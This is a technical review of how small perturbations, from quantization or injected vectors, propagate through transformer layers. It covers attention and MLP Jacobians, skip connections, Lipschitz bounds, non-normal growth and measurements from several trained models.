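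They also measured the spectral norm of the attention Jacobian on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT and in a randomly initialized GPT-2, the norm grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, and only inputs built to be difficult produced growth like $\sqrt n$. Trained GPT-2 was an exception, where the norm sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt n$. This doesn't contradict the bound, because normalized vectors in GPT-2 tended to be longer in longer passages, so $R$ rose along with $n$.

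All of these figures measure the errors at every position together, as one vector. Emadi instead measures the error at the worst position and obtains a bound with no sequence-length factor. Longer inputs can thus make the total error much larger by affecting more positions, while the bound at each position stays the same.

### How an error reaches later tokens

Only attention carries errors between tokens. An error at token $j$ reaches a later token $i$ through the value $v_j$, scaled by the attention weight $a_{ij}$, and through the key $k_j$, which alters the weights. An error at token $i$ also changes that token's query.

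With more layers, an error can also travel through intermediate tokens. To get from token 2 to token 5 in two layers, it can move directly in the first layer, move directly in the second, or stop at token 3 or 4 on the way. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) bounds the total effect by multiplying the attention weights along each path and summing over all paths, with the skip path counted as staying in place. The bound leaves out the derivative of softmax, so it covers errors carried by values but not those that change the attention weights.

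In many models, a large share of the attention weight goes to the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B went to this token. The marker is the same in every prompt and no token precedes it, so changing a later word cannot alter it, and the weight on it can't carry the effects of that change. In one Gemma 7B head they examined, the marker's value vector was also very short, so the head added little to the stream when it attended to the marker.

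They tested the idea by replacing one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" with "best". The change spread to later tokens much more strongly when they left out the marker. This supports the explanation, but Gemma normally receives the marker, so some of the difference could come from the unusual input.

*Chaos in reason* reports a more direct test of attention's role. It perturbs the prompt slightly, limits how far back attention can reach, and counts how many tokens the model generates before its text differs from the text generated from the original prompt. With a window of one token, nothing can pass between positions, and the texts never diverged. With very small windows, they diverged almost at once. Somewhat larger windows prevented divergence again, because the perturbed prompt dropped out of reach before it had changed any generated token. When the window was large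 enough to keep the prompt in reach, the texts diverged, but later than with very small windows. A wider window gives an error more routes to spread, but it also brings in more context that dilutes the error.

### The MLP

Most recent language models use a gated MLP, in which each hidden unit multiplies two linear functions of the input, one of them passed through a smooth nonlinearity. The common version is

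$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

The product rule gives its Jacobian, again with one term for each factor:

$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = W_{\text{down}}\big[\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W_{\text{up}} + \mathrm{diag}(g)\,W_{\text{gate}}\big],$$

with $s = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)$ and $g = (W_{\text{up}}x)\odot \mathrm{SiLU}'(W_{\text{gate}}x)$.

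The vectors $s$ and $g$ determine how strongly each hidden unit passes on an error. For a unit with a gate input of 3 and an up-projection of 2, raising the gate input by 0.1 changes the output by 0.22, and raising the up-projection by 0.1 changes it by 0.29. If the gate input is $-6$ instead, each of these changes alters the output by less than 0.003. The errors that matter in an MLP are therefore those that reach active units and those that push an inactive unit far enough to switch it on, though the Jacobian accounts only for the first kind.

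The older, ungated MLP has a simple Lipschitz bound. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) uses GeLU, whose slope never exceeds 1.1289, so the MLP's Lipschitz constant is at most $1.1289\,\|W_{\text{out}}\|\,\|W_{\text{in}}\|$. The MLP would reach this bound only if the direction that the first matrix stretches most landed exactly on the one that the second stretches most, with every relevant unit at its steepest slope. A gated MLP has no such bound over all inputs, because it multiplies two functions that both grow with $x$, so its derivative also grows with $x$. Like attention, it depends on the preceding normalization to keep its inputs within a fixed range.

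### Measured gains in two trained models

*Chaos in reason* measures each component separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 28 layers and 1,536 entries in its residual stream. For each MLP, it computes the full Jacobian at every token using automatic differentiation. The attention Jacobian covers every pair of positions and is too large to store, so the paper estimates only its spectral norm. It starts with a random error across the whole sequence and applies the Jacobian followed by its transpose, repeating the pair 50 times. Each round increases the share of the error that lies in the most-stretched direction, until that direction dominates.

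The spectral norm was above 1 at every layer for both attention and the MLP, and the MLP's increased toward the last layers. Phi-4-mini-instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, gave qualitatively the same results. So at every layer of both models, each component would enlarge an error in at least one direction. This is little evidence that an ordinary error would grow, because amplifying a single direction out of 1,536 is enough to put the spectral norm above 1.

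For the MLP there is also an average over directions,

$$\bar\lambda = \frac{\|J\|_F^2}{d},$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. *Chaos in reason* calls $\bar\lambda$ the average stretching factor, but it is the average of the *squared* factor. A value of 1.21 means that a typical random error becomes about 1.1 times as long. To see how far the two measures can differ, suppose that an MLP stretches one direction by 10 and halves the other 1,535. Its spectral norm is 10, but $\bar\lambda$ is only 0.31, and a typical error comes out a little over half as long as it went in.

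In the DeepSeek model, $\bar\lambda$ was above 1 at every layer except the first few. The MLPs in those early layers shrank a typical error while enlarging the worst one, and the later MLPs enlarged both. A simple formula reproduced the measured values closely:

$$\bar\lambda \approx \frac{\|W_{\text{down}}\|_F^2}{d\,d_{\mathrm{ff}}}\Big(\|W_{\text{gate}}\|_F^2\,\overline{g^2} + \|W_{\text{up}}\|_F^2\,\overline{s^2}\Big),$$

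where $d_{\mathrm{ff}}$ is the number of hidden units and the bars denote averages over them. It assumes that the contributions of different units don't systematically reinforce or cancel each other. The main discrepancy was in the second and third layers, where a few unusual tokens raised the average. An engineer could use the formula to estimate the average gain from the weights and a record of the activations, without computing any derivatives.

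These measurements include no such average for attention, so they don't show whether attention enlarges a typical error. Attention's spectral norm grew roughly as $\sqrt{N}$ with the number of tokens $N$, faster than the $N^{1/4}$ that Castin and colleagues found on ordinary text in BERT. The two results come from different models, and neither establishes how attention behaves in general.

The entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely they are spread, was between 0.4 and 0.8 of the maximum possible for the number of visible tokens. The Jacobian of softmax is zero only when one token has all the weight, so softmax still responds to changes in the scores. The strength of that response depends on how the weight is divided among tokens, which entropy does not fully determine.

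These gains apply to the error that enters the component, after normalization has rescaled it. Suppose an MLP doubles a typical error and the learned scales are all 1. The response is then only 0.23 times as long as the inherited error in the stream when $S = 8.6$, but 6.7 times as long when $S = 0.30$. So an MLP gain above 1 doesn't by itself show that an error in the stream will grow.

### The skip path

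The skip path makes the stream's Jacobian $I + J$, where $J$ now includes the normalization. The gain therefore depends on the direction of the response as well as its length. Newhouse and colleagues give the limiting case for a component with a Lipschitz constant of 1, in which the response equals the error, so adding it to the skip path doubles the error.

If an error lies exactly along the stream, normalization removes it before it reaches attention or the MLP. To first order, these components do not respond to it, and the skip path preserves it in full. Once the next update turns the stream slightly, part of the old error no longer lies along it, and the next component can respond to that part. This does not apply to the original transformer, whose normalization also acts on the skip path. Emadi shows that the Jacobian then has no separate identity term.

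Adding the identity matrix raises every eigenvalue by exactly 1. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) It does not do the same to the singular values, which are the stretching factors that determine how much an error can grow. For example,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I + J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

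The singular values of $J$ are 3 and 0, and those of $I+J$ are about 3.30 and 0.30, so $I+J$ more than triples an error in one direction and shrinks an error in another by 70%. The eigenvalues suggest instead that errors keep their size, since both are 0 for $J$ and both are 1 for $I+J$. The eigenvalues and singular values differ because $J$ takes an error in the second coordinate and writes it into the first. Matrices that turn errors into other directions in this way are called non-normal.

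Fernando and Guitchounts found that trained blocks behave like this at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the 64 input directions that each Jacobian stretches most with the corresponding output directions. A score of 1 would mean complete overlap, and chance would give about 0.016. For $J$ alone, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 throughout the model, so the strongest responses mostly point in different directions from the errors that cause them. For $I+J$, the overlap rose from about 0.04 near the start to 0.70 near the end.

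That rise comes mainly from the skip path. The ratio of $\|J\|_F$ to $\|I+J\|_F$ fell from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth, so the identity accounted for a growing share of the total. If the responses on average point neither along the errors nor against them, these ratios imply that a random error produces a response about 3.6 times its own length at the higher ratio and 0.6 times at the lower. This decline is probably due in part to the stream growing longer, because normalization then divides by a larger $S$ in later layers.

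## Worst-case bounds and measured Jacobians over many layers

The size of an error at the last layer depends on the gain of every block it has passed through. The simplest way to combine those gains is to assume the worst at each block. Let $\varepsilon_\ell$ be an upper limit on the length of block $\ell$'s source error, and let $K_\ell$ be the Lipschitz constant of the altered block's update. Xu proves that

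$$\|e_L\| \le \varepsilon_L + (1+K_L)\,\varepsilon_{L-1} + (1+K_L)(1+K_{L-1})\,\varepsilon_{L-2} + \dots + (1+K_L)\cdots(1+K_2)\,\varepsilon_1 .$$

Each source error is multiplied by a factor of $1+K$ for every later block.

The proof is short. The error after a block is the sum of the inherited error, the response and the source error, and a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. The response is at most $K_\ell$ times as long as the inherited error, so

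$$\|e_\ell\| \le (1+K_\ell)\,\|e_{\ell-1}\| + \varepsilon_\ell .$$

Since $e_0 = 0$, applying this inequality from the first block to the last gives the bound. The bound uses no linear approximation and holds for errors of any size.

If $K=1$ in all 32 blocks of a model, the bound multiplies the first block's error by $2^{31}$, about 2.1 billion, and the factors for all the blocks add up to about 4.3 billion. The bound is true but too loose to be useful. Even if each source error were a billionth as long as the stream, the bound would allow a final error four times the stream's length. In Chen and colleagues' four-bit Qwen3-32B, which has 64 blocks, the final error was only about a quarter as long as the stream.

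A value of 1 for $K$ is not especially pessimistic. The Jacobian norms that Fernando and Guitchounts report for Llama 3.1 8B imply that the last blocks respond to a random error with a change about 0.6 times its length, and that earlier blocks respond with a larger one. Each block's Lipschitz constant must be at least that large, so the bound multiplies the first block's error by at least about $1.6^{31}$, or 2 million. To bring that factor below 10, every $K$ would have to be under 0.08.

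The bound's main weakness is its assumption about direction. It is exact only if every response is as long as $K$ allows and points in the same direction as the inherited error. If the responses were just as long but perpendicular to the error, each block would multiply the error's length by $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2, and the first block's factor would be about 46,000 instead of 2.1 billion. Xu also uses the bound to explain why errors in early blocks are amplified most. An upper limit can't establish that, because the true gains could all be below 1, and then early errors would matter least.

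### Training a model to have a small bound

Newhouse and colleagues tried to make the bound useful by building it into training. They replaced the usual sum of stream and update with a weighted average,

$$h_\ell = \frac{N-1}{N}\,h_{\ell-1} + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{block}(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. If every block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, then so does the whole stack, however deep it is. They also removed the normalization, divided attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, and after every training step limited how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector.

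Their largest models had 145 million parameters. The baseline was a GPT-2-style model that its developers had tuned to train as fast as possible.

| Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Loss | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 39.4% | 3.280 | 0.7 billion |
| 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 0.7 billion |
| $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 0.7 billion |
| $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 2.8 billion |

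The model with a meaningful bound lost almost half of the baseline's accuracy. The one that matched the baseline needed four times as much text and had a bound of $10^{264}$. Each of its matrices could stretch a vector up to 16-fold, so an MLP with two matrices could stretch it up to 256-fold. The bound compounds these factors over all the layers.

The real sensitivity of that model is probably far below $10^{264}$. Its largest activation over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, which suggests that it operates far from the worst case. The weight constraints did help training, since the same architecture diverged without them.

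On a smaller task, it was less clear that the bound hurt performance. A three-layer model trained on Shakespeare reached a loss of 1.29 with a bound below 2, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. They also compared two small image classifiers with equal accuracy and bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy when they altered the images to fool it. A small enforced bound therefore goes with lower sensitivity, but no one has yet combined such a bound with competitive performance in a language model even as large as GPT-2.

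### Average growth in untrained networks

If the weights are random, the average case is easier to calculate than the worst case, and researchers did this before transformers existed. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) studied plain networks, which have no skip connections. On average, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by a factor that depends on the spread of the weights. Nearby inputs converge if the factor is below 1 (the ordered phase) and separate exponentially if it is above 1 (the chaotic phase). Over 50 layers, a factor of 1.2 on the squared distance multiplies the length of an error by 95, and a factor of 0.8 shrinks it to less than half a percent of its original length.

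Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed in *Deep Information Propagation* that gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Very deep plain networks could therefore train only close to the boundary between the two phases, called the "edge of chaos".

Skip connections make this boundary much less sharp. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, proved that growth is slower than exponential in many random residual networks. When the activation function is tanh, whose output lies between $-1$ and 1, each update has a limited length, so the squared length of the stream grows in proportion to depth $\ell$, and the inputs to tanh grow like $\sqrt\ell$. Because tanh is nearly flat except around zero, only about $1/\sqrt\ell$ of the units pass on a small error. The average gain on the squared norm is then about $1 + c/\sqrt\ell$ for some constant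 $c$, so the product of these gains over $L$ layers grows roughly as $e^{2c\sqrt L}$. Yang and Schoenholz proved this square-root exponent for gradients, which pass through the same random matrices in reverse.

Gradients can grow exponentially even with skip connections, as Yang and Schoenholz found in their full ReLU residual network. ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so the updates grow in proportion to the residual stream and the gain never falls.

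Their networks had neither attention nor normalization. Adding pre-normalization to the same rough calculation slows the growth further. If the layers' updates have equal norms and point in unrelated directions, the norm of the residual stream grows like $\sqrt\ell$, and normalization divides the error by that norm. The gain on the squared norm at layer $\ell$ becomes $1 + c/\ell$, and the product of these gains over $L$ layers grows only as a power of depth, $L^c$.

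With $c=1$ and 32 blocks, an error whose squared norm grows by a constant factor of $1+c$ per block would become 65,536 times as long. The tanh formula gives a factor of about 67. The formula with pre-normalization gives 5.7, but the stream also becomes 5.7 times as long, so the relative error stays the same.

The placement of the normalization matters when every layer adds an error. In *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) slightly changed all the weights of untrained transformers and measured how much the output moved. They predicted that the squared change in the output would be proportional to $\sum_i \beta_i^2$, where $\beta_i^2$ is the share of the stream's variance just after the $i$-th attention or MLP part that comes from that part's update.

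With pre-normalization, the stream has accumulated $i$ updates after part $i$, so the share is $1/i$ and the sum grows like $\log N$ for $N$ parts. With post-normalization, as in the original transformer, the stream returns to a standard size after every part, so the share stays constant and the sum grows like $N$. For the 64 parts of a 32-block model, the sum is 4.7 with pre-normalization and, assuming a constant share of one half, 32 with post-normalization.

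The measurements fitted both predictions closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. When Liu and colleagues used a real training step instead of random changes, the fit dropped to 0.75, probably because the errors in a training step are not random. The output of the post-normalized model still changed by orders of magnitude more.

*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) describes two more ways signals can degrade in untrained models, both caused by attention. If attention is spread evenly, it maps all the tokens to the same vector, though a strong enough skip path prevents this. If attention is concentrated on a few random tokens, training becomes unstable.

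### Why trained models need their own measurements

All these averages assume that the weights in different layers are independent. Training adjusts the layers together, so the next layer may systematically amplify or shrink a direction that one layer amplifies. Errors could therefore grow faster or more slowly than the averages imply, and the theory can't predict which.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, tracked the change during the training of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two small open models with 6 and 12 layers. At each checkpoint, Farid estimated the largest stretching factor of each block's Jacobian, including the skip path, and of the whole stack's Jacobian. The inputs were eight 16-token prompts, and the errors covered all 16 positions.

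In Pythia-160M, the average block's largest stretching factor, divided by the growth of the stream, rose from 1.8 to 8.8 during training. The largest factor for the whole stack rose only from about 220 to about 1,000. If the output of each block's most amplified direction had lined up with the next block's most amplified direction, the whole-stack factor after training would have been in the tens of trillions. Training made every block more sensitive to its worst direction, but it also made those directions line up less well between blocks.

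Farid's figures also imply that the stream's norm grew a few hundredfold over the 12 layers, so even the most amplified error grew only about fourfold relative to the stream. The results come from two small models and very short prompts, but they show that multiplying the worst cases of separate layers can greatly overestimate error growth, even when each worst case is measured accurately.

### How an error can grow when every eigenvalue is below 1

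Non-normal matrices, which turn errors into other directions, are another reason why summaries of single layers mislead. Suppose that every block of a model has the same Jacobian, skip path included:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, but some errors still grow over many blocks. An error of $(1, 0)$ shrinks by 10% at each block and ends at about 3% of its original length after 32 blocks. An error of $(0, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0.9)$ after one block, is nearly 8 times its original length after ten, and is still 2.4 times its original length after 32. It would become shorter than it was originally only at the 44th block.

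The growth comes from the 2 in the corner, which adds twice the second coordinate to the first at every step. Eigenvalues determine what happens after very many steps, but a transformer may stop long before then. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) gives a bound that covers the earlier steps too. If $\rho$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue and $V$ is the matrix of eigenvectors, an error after $t$ steps is at most $\|V\|\,\|V^{-1}\|\,\rho^t$ times its original length. With $\rho = 0.99$ and a prefactor of 1,000, the bound allows the error to exceed its original length for nearly 700 steps. The paper is about training steps, but the inequality also applies to layers that share one Jacobian.

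Every square matrix can be written, in suitable perpendicular axes, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal and zeros below it. This is its Schur form, and the entries above the diagonal are its non-normal part. $A$ is already in this form, and replacing its 2 with 0 would leave the eigenvalues unchanged and make every error shrink by 10% per block.

### Exact Jacobians of three larger models

Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact block Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They ran 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through the models and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each passage. They then used automatic differentiation to compute each block's full matrix of derivatives, which has 4,096 by 4,096 entries in Llama and OLMo. For OLMo, they repeated the work with its initial random weights to separate the effect of training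 from that of the architecture.

In all three trained models, the early blocks mostly turn errors into new directions, while the Jacobians of the late blocks are close to symmetric, consistent with the overlap scores for Llama in the previous section. A symmetric matrix stretches errors along a fixed set of perpendicular directions, so the directions it stretches most are the same at its input and output. In OLMo, the overlap between those input and output directions averaged 0.95 in the middle layers and 0.98 in the late layers before training, and 0.65 and 0.86 after. The late layers are therefore nearly symmetric even before training, while much of the turning in earlier layers is learned.

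In Llama's early layers, which Fernando and Guitchounts call "near-pure rotators", the most stretched direction grows about a million times as much as the least stretched one, whereas a true rotation would preserve length. The ratio falls to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers and rises again to between 100,000 and a million in the late ones.

They also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues in every layer come in complex pairs, which correspond to rotation within a plane. This percentage does not show that training produced the rotation, because a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers would have about 99% of its eigenvalues in such pairs.

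To follow an error from the first block to the last, they averaged each block's Jacobian over the passages and multiplied the 32 averages together (42 in Gemma). They then calculated the effective rank of the product,

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are its singular values. If seven directions are stretched equally and the rest go to zero, $r$ is 7. If one of two directions is stretched three times as much as the other, $r$ is only 1.4.

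The effective rank was 6.7 out of 4,096 for the whole of Llama and 5.9 out of 2,560 for Gemma. In OLMo it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so training concentrated the amplification about eightfold. To save computation, Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 largest singular values of the Llama and OLMo products, so no effective rank could exceed 512. This limit hardly affects Llama's 6.7, but it may have lowered OLMo's 326, so the true drop may be larger.

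Fernando and Guitchounts cite a similar result from James Golden, who froze the nonlinearities of Llama 3.2 3B and found that one to three directions dominate. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that the singular values of an averaged Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to its last layer also fall rapidly.

### Removing the non-normal part

The concentration could come from the eigenvalues of the blocks or from their non-normal parts. To separate the two, Fernando and Guitchounts put each averaged Jacobian in Schur form, multiplied only the entries above the diagonal by a constant, and recalculated the product. A constant of 0 removes the non-normal part, 1 leaves it as trained, and 2 doubles it.

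| Effective rank of the whole product | Removed | As trained | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The trained values for Llama and OLMo differ slightly from the 6.7 and 42 above because they come from a separate computation. Removing the non-normal part raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models, but had little effect in untrained OLMo. The overall size of the products also rose by several orders of magnitude as the non-normal part increased from zero, just as the corner entry increases the growth in the 2-by-2 example.

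Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that removing non-normality "largely dissolves" the concentration. That fits OLMo, whose effective rank returned almost to its untrained value. But in Llama, 45 directions out of 4,096 is still a very strong concentration, and what remains must come from the eigenvalues and from how the axes of successive blocks relate.

They also tested whether the concentration depends only on the size of the non-normal part. Replacing that part with random numbers of equal total size gave effective ranks of 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so the concentration depends on a structure that training produced. A second control kept the Schur form of each block but rotated its axes at random. This raised the effective rank only to 16.5 in Llama but to 305 in OLMo, so OLMo's concentration seems to depend on how the axes of different blocks align. OLMo's middle layers do show some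 alignment. With the skip path subtracted, the overlap between the directions one block writes most strongly and those the next block amplifies most reaches 0.15, compared with 0.016 expected by chance.

### Why a random error mostly misses the amplified directions

Suppose that a product amplifies 7 directions out of 4,096. A random error has no preferred direction, so each of the 4,096 perpendicular directions holds an equal share of its squared length on average. The seven together hold

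$$\frac{7}{4096} \approx 0.17\%$$

of the squared length. The part of the error that lies in them is $\sqrt{7/4096}$, or about 4%, as long as the whole.

If the product sent everything else to zero, it would have to amplify those seven directions 24-fold to return a random error to its original length. A test with random errors would then measure an overall gain of 1, even though an error in one of the seven directions would grow 24-fold. We can't tell from the effective rank alone which gain applies to the errors of a quantized model or a transcoder.

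Effective rank measures how much some directions dominate others, whatever the overall scale, so a low value also does not mean that the other directions disappear. Fernando and Guitchounts write that "only about seven survive end-to-end" in Llama. But if a product stretched seven directions 1,000-fold and left the other 4,089 unchanged, its effective rank would still be about 7.1, and errors in those 4,089 directions would arrive at full length. To tell whether errors in the weaker directions shrink, one needs both the singular values and the growth of the stream.

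### What these Jacobians leave out

Each model's product multiplies average Jacobians, and an average matrix can behave unlike any of the matrices that went into it. If a block triples an error in some direction on one passage, and triples and reverses it on another, the average of the two Jacobians sends that error to zero. Averaging can also spread amplification across more directions. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) construct matrices that each strongly amplify a different few directions, but whose average amplifies all directions equally.

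Ostrow and colleagues also computed Jacobians from a middle layer to the last in four open models, using 96 prompts ranging from poems to Python code. They found the same kind of mismatch between individual Jacobians and their mean. They prove that averaging favours directions whose effects are similar across contexts. The seven directions in Llama are therefore probably ones that many passages share, and a particular passage may amplify other directions that don't show up in the average.

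Fernando and Guitchounts also calculated each Jacobian with a single token in the block's context. A lone token attends only to itself, whatever its query and key. In a real prompt, most of a token's attention often goes to other tokens, such as the first one, as Barbero and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 405B. The single-token Jacobian therefore gives too much weight to an error in the token's own value and leaves out changes in the attention weights.

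It also leaves out errors that arrive from earlier tokens. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) points out that the attention matrix is itself non-normal, because no token can attend to a later one and so every entry on one side of the diagonal is zero. Errors can therefore grow temporarily as they spread across positions, in addition to any growth within a position. Farid's Jacobians include this effect, but only for 16 tokens.

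Finally, a Jacobian describes infinitesimal errors, but quantized and replacement models often have large ones. In the three-position attention example from the previous section, the Jacobian predicts that an error in the last position grows 67-fold. That is accurate for an error of 0.01, but an error of 1 grows only tenfold, because one position has nearly all the attention before the error gets that large. The Jacobian can also predict too little growth, for example when a large error switches on an inactive MLP unit.

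## Injecting one perturbation and following it through a trained model

A researcher can add a known vector to the residual stream of a trained model and measure the resulting difference at every later layer. This avoids most of the approximations behind calculations with an averaged Jacobian. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes how normalization shrinks an error and weight matrices enlarge it, in alternation, but leaves it to experiments to find which effect is larger in trained models.

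### The procedure

The researcher runs the model twice on the same tokens. In the second run, they add a vector $\alpha v$ to the stream after one layer, at one token position, where $v$ has length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the size. At each later layer $\ell$, they record

$$\|e_\ell\|, \qquad \frac{\|e_\ell\|}{\|h_\ell\|}, \qquad \cos(\hat h_\ell, h_\ell), \qquad e_\ell \cdot v .$$

To follow the perturbation through the layers, the researcher measures the norm of the error, its relative norm, the cosine similarity between the altered and original residual streams, and the projection of the error onto the injected direction. The KL divergence between the original and altered output distributions measures the effect on the output. The researcher repeats this over many prompts and several directions, since random and learned directions can behave very differently.

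Both runs have to read the same text. If the model generates freely, a small error can eventually change one token, and the two runs have different inputs from then on. This happened in about 90% of the pairs of runs in *Chaos in reason*. The two runs in these pairs chose identical tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank during that time. They then separated abruptly at the first differing token.

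Researchers also have to measure later token positions, because attention carries the error to them. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) corrupted some of the inputs to a small 10-layer attention-only transformer trained on number sequences, then restored the clean activations at selected positions. At layer 0, restoring a corrupted position changed the correct token's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. By layers 3 to 4, restoring corrupted positions had almost no effect, and restoring uncorrupted ones had a larger effect. Testing only the corrupted positions would have wrongly suggested that the damage had disappeared.

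### Choosing the size

The norm of the stream varies so much between models and layers that an absolute value of $\alpha$ is hard to interpret. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) sets $\alpha$ to a tenth of the median norm at the layer of injection. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) multiplies its chosen strength by the typical norm at that layer.

To check whether the response is linear, the researcher halves $\alpha$. The error at every later layer should also halve, and the KL divergence should fall to about a quarter, because for small errors it is roughly proportional to the square of the error. If either falls by a clearly different factor, the measured gain applies only to errors of about the size tested.

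A stricter check compares the measured change in the output with the change predicted from the derivatives. Garg and Beck took the difference between the streams of a clean and a corrupted prompt and added 25%, 50%, 75% or all of it to the clean stream. At 25%, the linear prediction was close to the measured change in the logit. At 100%, the gap between the predicted and measured changes was up to about eight times larger for prompts that the model then got wrong than for those it still got right.

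Rounding sets a lower limit on $\alpha$. *Chaos in reason* used FP16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are $2^{-11}$, or about 0.00049, apart. Once the injected perturbation was very small, shrinking it further no longer reduced the error in later layers, which stayed at about this level. With perturbations that small, the two runs differ mainly by rounding. The main experiments could use perturbations with lengths of 0.00025 to 0.0005 because these were the lengths at the token embeddings, before the first layers enlarged them.

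The floor depends on the number format. In the same range, the spacing between numbers is eight times larger in bfloat16, at about 0.004, but only about 0.00000006 in 32-bit arithmetic. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) uses 32-bit precision for all its measurements, which makes rounding negligible for most purposes.

These spacings apply to a single entry of the stream. Rounding 1,536 entries independently to the FP16 spacing would produce an error vector about 0.0055 long, eleven times the spacing. Measuring the floor is therefore safer than calculating it. This can be done by halving the injection until the later error no longer halves.

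### How the error changes with depth

*Chaos in reason* perturbed the embedding of a single token in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using many perturbations of the same length. The error grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. Phi-4-mini-instruct behaved the same way.

The early growth would be expected from normalization, since the stream's norm is usually smallest near the embeddings. Growth of the stream can't explain the late decrease, because the paper measured the error's absolute norm, which stream growth doesn't reduce. The last layers' responses to the error must therefore have pointed against it on average. *Chaos in reason* suggests that the middle layers spread the perturbation while mixing in context, and that the last layers converge on a next token, but the experiment doesn't test this.

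In the level middle section, the error was proportional to the initial perturbation raised to the power $0.993 \pm 0.007$. Doubling the perturbation therefore made the later error 1.99 times as large, almost exactly what a linear response predicts. The exponent does not measure whether the error grows or shrinks across layers, because an error that doubled at every layer and one that halved at every layer would both have an exponent of 1.

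*Detecting the Disturbance* followed much larger, meaningful perturbations through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It computed a direction for a concept such as "dust" by taking the model's average activation for that word and subtracting the average for a set of unrelated words. It then added this vector to every token of one sentence. Over later layers, the cosine between the altered and original streams returned towards 1. The paper takes this and the decaying projection mentioned earlier as evidence that the network attenuates the perturbation.

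Neither measurement establishes that the whole error shrank. Other results in the same paper suggest that part of its effect moved to another token, where it grew stronger as the injected direction faded. In one test, the model had to identify which of five sentences had received an injection at layer 2. At layer 3, all 32 attention heads increased their attention most to the injected sentence. The paper also decoded an answer at intermediate layers by applying the output layer to the stream at the last token. This answer was correct 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing.

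The model could name the sentence only when the injection came early. With ten sentences to choose from, accuracy reached 88% for injections at layer 2 but fell to chance beyond layer 8. *Detecting the Disturbance* attributes this to later injections having too few layers left to influence the answer. But it used the same absolute strengths at every layer while the residual stream grew with depth, so later injections were also smaller relative to the stream.

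Perturbations injected in early layers tend to survive less well than those injected later. *Through the Looking Glass* measured how much of an injected vector still pointed in its original direction at the output. The score was 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2 and between 0.33 and 0.81 for those added before layer 11, depending on the kind of direction. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) found a similar difference in a vision transformer by swapping the part of the activation that encodes how far away things in an image are. A swap at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect one layer later and 18% four layers later, but a swap at layer 1 kept only 12% after one layer. The paper concludes that each block partly recalculates these distances using the rest of the activation.

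An error's projection on its original direction can also fall because later layers represent the same information along a different direction. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) extracted directions for the same concepts at different layers of four models. The absolute cosine between a concept's directions was about 0.5 for layers two apart and near chance for layers eight apart.

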